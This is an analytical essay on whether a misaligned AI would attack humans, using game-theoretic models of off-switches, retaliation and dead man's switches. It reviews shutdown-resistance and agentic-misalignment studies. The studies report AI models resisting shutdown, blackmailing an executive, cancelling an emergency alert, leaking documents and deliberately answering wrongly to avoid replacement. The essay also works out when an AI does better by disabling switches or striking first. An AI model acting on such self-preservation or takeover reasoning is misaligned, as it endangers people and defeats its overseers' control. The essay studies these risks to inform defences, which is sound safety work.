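Suppose retaliation cuts what the AI gains from a one-sided attack from 5000 to 2500. The AI now does better by leaving humans alone if they leave it alone too. But human strength cannot produce peace in this game unless humans also have a reason to hold back. If they can still gain 5000 from a one-sided attack, they will attack, and the AI will expect this and attack as well. Their payoff from such an attack must also fall below the 3000 they get from peace. That could happen if the AI does work that people cannot easily replace, or if it could retaliate too.

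Suppose they do, and both payoffs are 2500. Peace is then stable if each side trusts the other, but mutual attack is stable too. What the AI does depends on $q$, its estimate of the chance that humans will attack. It attacks if

$$1000q + 2500(1-q) > 3000(1-q),$$

which is true when $q$ is above one third. If retaliation is more damaging and leaves the AI with only 1500 from a one-sided attack, the threshold rises to 0.6.

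If the AI's first strike destroys the means of retaliation, the payoff stays at 5000 and nothing deters the attack. Suppose instead that retaliation would wipe out everything the AI had gained, but the means of retaliation might not survive the attack or might never be used. A 50% chance that retaliation works lowers the expected payoff to 2500, and a 70% chance lowers it to 1500. If the chance is below 40%, the expected payoff stays above 3000 and the AI attacks whatever it expects humans to do. Salib and Goldstein vary the payoff for one-sided attacks from 5000 to 3999 and find that both sides still attack. Up to a point, then, lowering the payoff from an attack has no effect on whether it happens.

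The thresholds look less reassuring because shutdown and retraining count as human attacks in this game. Software companies routinely retire old versions of their products, so a misaligned AI might put $q$ close to 1. Even if it gained nothing from a one-sided attack, it would still attack when $q$ was above 0.75, because it gets 1000 from fighting and nothing from being shut down.

Retaliation can deter an AI in that position only if it also makes a two-sided war, in which both sides attack, worse for the AI. Suppose the AI would still get 1500 from a one-sided attack, but the value of a two-sided war falls from 1000 to 250. The threshold then rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. An AI that is certain of being shut down still has a reason to fight unless fighting is worth nothing to it. Lowering $q$ would be easier, and there are some grounds for optimism about this, since Fearon thinks a few states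 facing an assurance game could easily settle it by talking. Talking works when each side would attack only out of fear, so it does not help much when a company wants to replace its AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Striking now or waiting

The game has a single round, so it cannot show when an AI would attack. Saklakov's model, in which an AI can pay a one-off cost to end the risk of shutdown, has many. Let $h$ be the chance of shutdown in each period, and let $\gamma$ measure the AI's patience, so that a reward one period later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. The largest cost the AI would accept, counted in periods of reward, is

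$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

The first term is the value of a future without the risk of shutdown, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. For a very patient AI with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk of shutdown in each period, the limit is 99 − 50.25, or about 49 periods of reward. A less patient AI, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10% risk, would give up fewer than four periods of reward. An AI that values the next period half as much as the present one never attacks.

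By the same formula, cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% lowers the patient AI's limit from 49 periods to about 8. If the AI would lose 20 periods of reward in a conflict, that reduction alone is enough to prevent an attack. Humans could also prevent one by raising that loss above 49 periods, as long as they did not also make shutdown more likely.

In Saklakov's analysis, the AI attacks immediately or never. Its chance of success and the losses from conflict stay constant, so waiting only exposes it to more risk. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable over time, which Goldstein expects it to do.

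Suppose an AI cares only about succeeding, and has a 40% chance of success if it attacks now and a 70% chance if it attacks next year. If there is a 30% risk that its owner replaces it before then, waiting gives it a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, chance of success, so it waits. If the risk is 50%, waiting gives it only a 35% chance, so it attacks now. It does better by attacking now whenever the risk is above about 43%. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point in a footnote, saying that delay is valuable to an attacker who can use it to plan, as long as the attacker does not lose the chance to go first.

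How human defences affect this choice depends on when they make an attack harder. If they halve the AI's chances in both years, to 20% and 35%, the dividing line stays at 43%, so the attack is less likely to succeed but its timing doesn't change. If they make an attack harder only this year, the AI has more reason to wait. If the AI can see that defences now being built will cut next year's chance to 30%, it should strike at once, even with no risk of replacement. A government that announces a five-year defence programme may therefore be most at risk before the programme is finished.

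An AI that does not attack now may attack later. In the example with a 30% risk of replacement, waiting reduces the chance that the AI ever attacks from 100% to 70%, because its owner may replace it first, but raises the chance of a successful takeover from 40% to 49%. An AI that cares only about success waits only when it expects waiting to improve its chances, but humans benefit from the delay if they use the time better than the AI expects, for instance by discovering its plans or building a safer replacement.

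Salib and Goldstein see the same danger in any arrangement that keeps the peace while an AI grows stronger. Humans might have beaten the weaker system, with heavy losses, and then wisely decided not to build another. They would have no hope of beating a much stronger one, and no chance to learn from the mistake. The stronger AI might still kill fewer people, if Greenblatt is right that weaker AIs would kill more to win.

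For humans to prevent an attack altogether, peace has to be worth something to the AI. If living under human control gave it half of what victory would, and its owner were not going to replace it, it would turn down this year's 40% chance of success but take next year's 70% chance. Defences would have to keep its chance below 50% every year. If peace gave it 80% of what victory would, it would turn down both chances. Contract and property rights are one proposed way to make peace worth more to an AI. If a growing AI will eventually be able to defeat retaliation, the threat of retaliation only delays an attack, and the AI also needs a reason not to attack once it is strong enough.

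### Where the models are weakest

All these models treat humanity as one player, but the people who decide whether to shut down an AI are not the only ones who would suffer if it fought back. Salib and Goldstein observe that an AI company gets the benefits of a shutdown while most of the risk falls on everyone else. In the altered game, peace depends on humans gaining less from attacking the AI than from leaving it alone. Even if this holds for humanity as a whole, the company's managers might gain more from attacking. They would then go ahead with the shutdown, and the AI could not prevent it by threatening humanity in general. This seems a more serious problem than the exact size of the payoffs.

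Treating the AIs as one player is also questionable. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. They also suggest that the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of companies racing to build them. If there are several different AIs, the one with a 70% chance of success next year may be a rival or a successor with other goals, and an AI that expects this has little reason to wait.

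Separate AIs might be easier to deter, however. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him, but only if its members coordinate. Similarly, humans who could destroy only a few AIs might deter many, if the AIs could not agree on which of them should take the risk. Goldstein therefore suggests building AIs that think in very different ways.

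The payoff for peace is harder to defend than the payoffs for war. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI at peace gets 3000 because humans let it pursue its own goals. But they also explain that no company would choose to let a misaligned system do this, since every hour the AI spends on its own goals is an hour of lost work. For an AI that works full-time for its owner, peace may be worth a few hundred, and a one-sided attack worth 1500 would then be tempting. Retaliation that looks more than sufficient in the game could fail to deter such an AI.

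*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that a game in which each side has one turn, and can only attack or surrender, is too static because it leaves no room for humans to show a developing AI that they are willing to cooperate. The objection is reasonable while the AI is still weak, since humans can then make small concessions and see how it responds. It is less convincing once either side can destroy the other. Fearon points out that the usual strategy for repeated games, cooperating until the other side cheats and then punishing it, fails when the first betrayal may eliminate the victim.

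The same paper notes that humans could no longer enforce an arrangement with an AI that had surpassed them, and the models are of little use in that case. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the world's resources, fighting is worth about 98% of the total to it, so humans could bargain for 2% at most. As the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty and the damage approaches zero, the share humans could bargain for also approaches zero.

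## Does an off-switch restrain an AI or give it a reason to strike first?

An off-switch is any means humans have of shutting down, retraining or replacing an AI. If it works, it can end an attack quickly and without killing anyone. But humans can also use it on an AI that has attacked nobody, so it is a constant threat to any AI whose goals require it to keep running.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether the switch would still work after the AI had moved against it. Let $h$ be the chance that humans switch the AI off if it stays peaceful, and $k$ the chance that the switch still works once the AI has attacked. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI cares only about staying on and that nothing except the switch can stop it. It stays on with probability $1-h$ if it waits and $1-k$ if it attacks, so it does better by attacking when

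$$k < h.$$

Say that $h$ is 30%. If the switch would work 95% of the time even after an attack, attacking gives the AI a 5% chance of staying on and waiting gives it 70%, so it waits. If the AI could disable the switch 90% of the time by moving first, attacking gives it a 90% chance of staying on, so it attacks. With no switch, this AI would be certain to stay on and would have no reason to attack. A switch that the AI can probably disable is therefore the dangerous kind, for the same reason that Wohlstetter's exposed bombers were dangerous, because it threatens the AI if it waits but probably won't work after an attack.

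An AI with goals beyond staying on might attack anyway, in which case a poor switch is better than none. Other defences also help. If they would defeat half of all attacks, an attack with the vulnerable switch in place has only a 45% chance of success, so the AI goes back to waiting.

The chance $h$ is hard to keep low because owners have a commercial reason to replace even a mildly misaligned system, as Salib and Goldstein point out. As $h$ approaches 1, only a nearly perfect switch removes the AI's reason to attack.

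For now, off-switches can be quite reliable. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that text in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until the program running the model executes it. Engineers can put the stop in that program or in the power supply, where the model cannot reach it. This works less well once an AI has copies on computers that its owner does not control. The remaining options, such as shutting down the internet, are far more disruptive.

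How engineers protect the switch also affects the death toll. If the switch is a single cable, an AI could disable it without hurting anyone. If thousands of people in different places can each cut the power, it is much harder to disable, but an AI that tries anyway may have to incapacitate all of them.

### A bargain over power

Humans and an AI might try to reach an agreement over the off-switch. Goldstein thinks this would be unusually difficult, because whichever side gave way would also be weaker in every later dispute. He compares the off-switch to the Golan Heights in the 1967 Six-Day War, where no bargain was possible because whichever side held the high ground would have a decisive military advantage.

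The bargaining model shows why an AI might refuse an off-switch. Suppose, as before, that war destroys a fifth of the resources and the AI has an even chance of winning, so it will not accept less than 40%. Humans offer it half of everything if it accepts an off-switch. The switch would cut its chance of winning to 10%, making war worth only 8% to it. Humans could then reduce its share to 9% and it would still prefer peace. An AI that foresees this will refuse the original offer, even though half is more than it expects to get from war.

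A switch that covered only some of the AI's computers would have the same flaw. It might lower the AI's chance of winning to 30%, and humans could then cut the AI's share to about 24%.

Developers can avoid this bargain by installing the switch before the AI is strong enough to refuse it, which is roughly the present situation. But a stronger AI may later demand that they remove the switch, and humans would then be the ones giving up power in return for a promise.

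### An AI that lets humans decide

Humans and the AI would have nothing to bargain over if the AI wanted humans to have the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a rational machine would want this. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$, which the human knows but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

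The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth the average of $U$ with all the bad cases replaced by zero. This can't be worse than the robot's other options:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0).$$

For example, suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4, or 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the human stops the plan in the bad cases. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that its plan is good.

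Human error reduces this gain. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8-12e$, and the robot should bypass a human who errs more than a third of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. It is about 4% if the robot puts the chance of a bad outcome at 2% instead of 20%, and a robot that is certain of $U$ defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer its passenger an off-switch.

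Their calculations with fallible humans assumed that the robot's belief about $U$ was bell-shaped and that the humans' mistakes followed a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Why the result fails without shared aims

The robot defers because the human's decision is evidence about what it is trying to achieve. A misaligned AI has a different goal. Suppose the same plan would give such an AI computing power worth 5 to it, whether or not humans benefit. If it acts at once, it gets 5. If it waits, humans approve the plan only 80% of the time, so it expects 4. It does better by disabling the switch, and uncertainty about what humans want doesn't change this, because it isn't trying to satisfy them.

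Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the related point that a robot never does better by waiting than by taking its best other option if it treats the human as an ordinary part of its surroundings, like lightning that might strike it.

However, the AI does not have to share all human aims for the result to hold. Suppose it still gains 5 when the plan is good for humans, but loses 5 when the plan is bad for them. Acting at once is now worth 3 and waiting is worth 4, so it waits. The result depends on whether the AI also dislikes the outcomes that humans would use the switch to prevent.

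Philosophers disagree about how likely an AI is to resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad argues that a request is evidence that something is badly wrong, and that an agent that gives human preferences any weight may prefer to comply. The paper gives the example of Thorstad's dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

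Thorstad is right that an imperfectly aligned AI need not be indifferent to human welfare. But this reply applies only to an AI that has some concern for people. The AI in the first-strike argument may have none, or may value something else far more.

Designers could also try to remove the AI's interest in staying on. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes AIs that want humans to shut them down, so the switch would be a reward rather than a threat. Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that such an AI would have reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not very serious, though it could become serious if the AI learned that causing harm was the quickest way to get switched off.

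Another approach is to make the AI neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button if that lets it collect more coins. The neutral agents choose at random between a short game and a long one, then collect as many coins as they can in that time. Neutrality removes one motive for fighting over the switch. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up the longer game about half the time, however many coins it would have collected there.

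### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether existing models would let a computer script shut them down. As Thorstad describes the study, the researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

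When they were not told to allow shutdown, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it between 88% and 95% of the time. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had told them to finish the problems. When the user's message also told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

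Reports of the study differ on that last figure. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) says Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time under the strongest instruction. The gap may be due to where the instruction was placed. *The Law of Stop* reports that most models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over anything a user types.

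Critics replied that the instructions were confusing. When a team at Google DeepMind reworded them to tell three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad reports that it also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. That news should have made the models resist more if they had mainly been trying to survive, so it seems they were trying to finish their maths problems.

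That is reassuring about these models, because a model that stops when given a clear request has no settled goal that it will defend against its user. Thorstad adds that the test involved no serious harm and that most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern. The result is less reassuring about off-switches in general. An AI can want to avoid shutdown just to finish a task, and the formula for when an AI attacks does not depend on why it wants to stay on.

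### Anthropic's replacement tests

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" used a more serious threat and gave the models a chance to hurt someone. As Salib (2025) describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, a model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon.

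Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of the models:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Salib reports that the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic itself called this setup "extremely contrived".

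In control runs without a threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Some models blackmailed even when they learned that the replacement would have the same goals, so blackmail did not require a clash of goals. Not every kind of harm required a threat of replacement, either. In another scenario, the researchers assured the models that they were safe from replacement, but the company's new aims conflicted with the goal the researchers had given them. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a competitor, at rates from 4% to 100%.

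So the threat made blackmail more common in this setting, though the researchers had left the models few other ways to respond. Emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Salib accepts that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first, but observes that real models will also face replacements they cannot prevent by arguing.

Anthropic later attributed this behavior in its own models to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In an unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in much science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

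If that is right, the blackmail came more from what the models had read than from any calculation of their interests, which suggests that different training could reduce it. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas worked even better on Anthropic's tests. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test.

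A perfect score is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide misalignment without removing much of it. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

### Does the threat of replacement itself raise harmful behaviour?

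Two larger studies from 2026 had different results. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic office and computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

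The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When a task was already critical, adding a threat to the model's existence had no real effect on the rate (−0.5 percentage points). Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 points. These models broke rules mainly when they could not otherwise complete their work.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated human asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own error. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include protesting before complying, but in 70% of the runs that showed self-preservation, the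 outcome the human wanted did not happen.

When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that preserved the agent's data, and changed nothing else, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the desired outcome fell from 24% to 12%. In another comparison, agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences.

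The studies' results probably differ because the shortcut in most of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks helped to finish the job but did little to save the model, while the agent in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios could protect itself by failing to do what the human needed. A threat of replacement seems to matter most when the model has a way to avoid it, which is also a premise of the first-strike argument.

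AI agents sometimes resisted removal to protect something other than themselves. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents obstructed cost cuts that would remove an ordinary software tool at least as often as cuts that would remove the agents themselves. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and the researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents. In the clinic case, backing up the notes would do more to prevent resistance than promising the agent that it would keep running.

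The comparison between deletion and restriction suggests that humans can make an off-switch less provocative without weakening it. A switch that pauses an AI and keeps its data stops an attack as well as one that deletes the AI, and developers could go further by promising to preserve retired models. But while replacing deletion with restriction cut blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, it hardly changed them for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A pause would also do little to reassure an AI that expects it to be permanent.

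The outcome also depends on who has to act. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it blocked the step in 82% of self-preservation cases, mostly by agreeing to it and then never doing it. When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, the agent blocked it in fewer than half of such cases. Agents objected slightly more often in the scheduled version, but their objections were less likely to change the outcome.

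### What tests can show about a first strike

Many models suspect that they are in a test, and this can change what they do. In Anthropic's 2025 study, as Zhang and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it described the situation as a test. These groups depend on the model's own descriptions, so the gap does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. Salib notes, however, that when models were prompted to consider whether they were in an evaluation, they also did less harm in the runs where they suspected one. Low rates of harm in the laboratory might therefore understate how often models would do harm outside it.

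The newer evidence is less clear. Zhang and colleagues had records of three models' reasoning, in which two of the models called almost every scenario a test but showed self-preservation anyway. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Some models may have treated the scenario as a story and played the expected part, in which case the tests overstate the danger.

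Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. No study gave strong grounds for predicting what models would do in real use. They suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to run tests that provide such grounds for the most dangerous behaviours.

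A realistic test of whether an AI would strike first would need an AI that could win. The models in these experiments could not have overpowered humanity, so their behaviour cannot show what they would do if they could. An AI that accepts shutdown may do so because it shares human aims, or because it expects resistance to fail.

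## Would a dead man's switch or a threat of retaliation deter a misaligned AI?

An off-switch works only if somebody is alive and free to press it, so an AI might try to kill or capture those people first. A dead man's switch avoids this problem because it acts when people stop sending a signal. On many trains, the driver has to keep a pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses. A similar device could cut the power to a data centre after an attack or carry out threatened retaliation. Nuclear strategists considered automatic retaliation decades before anyone proposed it for AI.

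### Doomsday machines and the Soviet Perimeter system

Herman Kahn, then a strategist at RAND, described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, deep underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would monitor sensors across the United States and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. No American would have to decide whether to retaliate, so an enemy could not hope that the president would lose his nerve.

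Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. He thought it might deter better than any existing weapon, because it was frightening, cheap and almost certain to respond. But if deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill far too many people and nobody could stop it.

The Soviet Union built a more cautious system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders could turn it on during a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether the links to the military command still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and decided against it.

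Automation can make up for a victim's reluctance to retaliate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. But people also catch mistakes, as in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

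Even a doomsday machine that never misfires may not reduce expected deaths. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack that would kill half of humanity, so the expected loss is 10%. If the machine halves the chance of an attack but kills everyone if one happens, the expected loss is still 10%. If it cuts the chance to 4%, it reduces expected deaths only if the risk of a misfire stays below about 6% over the whole period. Over twenty years, that is about 0.3% a year, and nobody could run a full test to check that the risk was that low.

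### Aiming the threat at an AI

Kahn's doomsday machine would do little to deter a misaligned AI, which might not mind if everyone died. To deter it, a threat would have to target something the AI needs, such as chips or electricity.

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes the most ambitious plan of this kind. Every computing device would have a feature for deleting AIs, physically separate from the main processor so that an AI able to rewrite any software could not reach it. Humans could then remove one superintelligent AI or all of them, worldwide. Governments would also work out in advance which devices they could not clean and would have to destroy. Dead man's switches would trigger the deletion if no humans were left or if anyone tampered with the system. This addresses Elon Musk's worry that an AI could kill the people with authority to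 switch it off.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy compare this to criminal law. Police do not watch everyone all the time, because people mostly restrain themselves when they might be caught and punished. An AI that knew humans could delete it, and could not tell when they were looking, might also restrain itself. The plan also includes a shelter where AIs could leave backups, so that humans could revive them after a general deletion.

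The difficulty is covering enough devices. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy themselves assume that a superintelligent AI could hide in routers, cameras and old thumb drives, where the best experts couldn't detect it. If enough of the world's devices lack the deletion feature, the AI can keep a copy on one of them and ignore the threat.

A simple dead man's switch is a mechanical timer that cuts power to a computing cluster unless operators reset it every week. A mistaken shutdown would waste some computing time, so people can safely let this switch act automatically. More drastic versions would shut down the electricity grid or set off nuclear weapons to wreck electronics. These would hurt a widely spread AI more, but would also make a false alarm far more deadly.

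The signal that triggers a dead man's switch matters as much as the damage the switch does. A switch that fires when everyone is dead gives the AI a reason to keep a few people alive or to forge the signal. The AI could also imprison the operators and make them reset the timer. Such a switch might therefore prevent extinction without preventing a takeover.

One suggested remedy is to implant the switches in randomly chosen people, so that the AI would not know whom to spare. Suppose 1,000 people carry them. If the AI killed 0.1% of humanity, the chance that at least one carrier died would be 63%, and if it killed 1%, the chance would be over 99.99%. But around eight of the thousand would die in an ordinary year, so each implant would have to distinguish a heart attack from an AI attack. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of misfiring in a year, the chance of at least one misfire would be about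 1% a year, which is far too high if the implants set off nuclear weapons. Requiring ten implants to fire together would almost remove that risk, but the AI could then kill 40 million people with only about a 3% chance of triggering the response.

### What the AI stands to lose

Salib and Goldstein object that a further penalty adds nothing for an AI that already expects deletion. They draw on the economist George Stigler, who made the same point about capital punishment. If robbery is already punished by hanging, a robber faces no further penalty for killing the witness.

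In principle, humans might be able to threaten an AI with something worse than deletion. An AI that wanted to preserve forests, for example, would lose more if people burned down the forests as well as deleting it. But people would have to know what the AI wanted, and if developers knew that much about their systems, misalignment would be a smaller problem.

A dead man's switch works differently from a penalty for a failed attack, because it takes away what the AI would gain by winning. Let $V$ be what victory is worth to the AI and $W$ what staying under human control is worth. As before, $s$ is the chance that an attack succeeds and $h$ the chance that humans shut down a peaceful AI. Let $r$ be the chance that retaliation destroys everything the AI has won. If a failed attack and a shutdown both leave the AI with nothing, it does better by attacking when

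$$s(1-r)V > (1-h)W.$$

Suppose $V$ is 100, $W$ is 20 and an attack has a 40% chance of success. Without retaliation, attacking is worth 40, so the AI attacks. If retaliation works 60% of the time, attacking is worth only 16, so an AI that is sure of being left alone waits. But with a 30% chance of shutdown, waiting is worth only 14, so the AI attacks. With a 95% chance of shutdown, waiting is worth 1, and retaliation would have to work more than 97.5% of the time to deter an attack.

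So the argument that punishment adds nothing does not rule out a dead man's switch, but it shows how reliable the switch would have to be to deter an AI that expects deletion. It also suggests a danger in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's plan. The power to delete every AI on Earth raises $r$, but it may also raise $h$ unless the AI trusts people to use that power only in response to an attack. The shelter should help, since an AI with a safe backup has less to fear from a general deletion. But the plan also calls for each AI to know that humans can replace it with one better adapted to its job, which gives it another reason to fear them.

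### Would people carry out the threat?

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers three measures that retaliation on a global scale might involve. It examines whether they could defeat an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. The paper doesn't assess deterrence, but its findings are still relevant, because a threat to use a weapon that probably won't work gives an AI little reason to hold back.

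The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, where they produce electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics. A strong pulse induces about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, but buildings give a lot of protection. Windowless metal siding cuts the field's strength tenfold, and large data centres may well have similar shielding. Vermeer estimates that exposing the whole contiguous United States to strong pulses would take 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The warheads would have to go off at intervals, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between blasts. This would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own missiles.

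Shutting down the internet would be less violent but not much easier. The US government could try to take over the companies that carry most long-distance traffic and stop them from routing it, but most of those companies are probably based abroad. It might have more success shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But most lookups would keep working for about a day from local copies, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

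Physically disconnecting the whole internet isn't feasible, because it has over 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables are in place or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But the AI would still be running on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to hunt it down without the internet.

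The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other measures and would do less damage, but they are speculative. A program independent enough to find and delete a rogue AI might also escape human control.

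Vermeer gives no estimate of how many people any of these measures would kill, but expects massive damage from a pulse attack, especially to electricity supplies, and serious harm to people from a long internet shutdown. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. If people know which computers the AI is using, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would do much less harm.

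A threat to destroy the power grid is less credible because carrying it out would also harm the survivors. Suppose an AI has killed a tenth of humanity, taken control and shown no sign of killing more. Destroying the grid would leave the survivors without running water or working hospitals, and it might not disable the AI. They could reasonably decide to leave the power on, and an AI that expected this would not be deterred. An automatic switch would make the threat more credible by removing that choice, but it would also kill people who would have chosen to keep the power on.

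A government would also need to understand what was happening before it could decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Its members had to work out what the attack meant for national security as well as recommend a response. An AI could exploit the time this takes, especially if it could make its attack look like another country's.

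### Convincing the AI

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter Americans who did not know about it. It was useful mainly because it reassured Soviet leaders. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less need to launch missiles in response to a doubtful warning.

A switch meant to deter an AI cannot be completely secret, but whatever people reveal about it may help the AI disable it. Vermeer raises a similar problem about the programs that would compete with a rogue AI for computing power. Their makers would like to include a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find that switch and use it first. Humans could perhaps prove that thousands of timers exist without revealing where they all are, which would make the switches like Wohlstetter's protected bombers.

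Modest switches are easier to test than catastrophic ones. Operators could let a timer run out during a drill, and the AI could see the cluster lose power. They can't test a worldwide electromagnetic pulse this way. Vermeer says its effect on electronics is probably unknowable without setting one off, so humans and the AI would both be guessing. An AI might be cautious if unsure, but it might also conclude that humans are unsure too and will not risk so much for an uncertain result.

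An operator who controls the signal could threaten to let the timer run out unless the AI or its owner did them a favour. Requiring several people to agree before the signal stops would prevent this, but it would also let the AI keep the signal going by coercing just one of them.

### An AI that can wait

Governments will not shut down the electricity supply while an AI behaves well. An AI that understands this can keep behaving well until it could survive any retaliation. This is the most serious objection to retaliation as a lasting solution, because it applies even if the switch works as intended.

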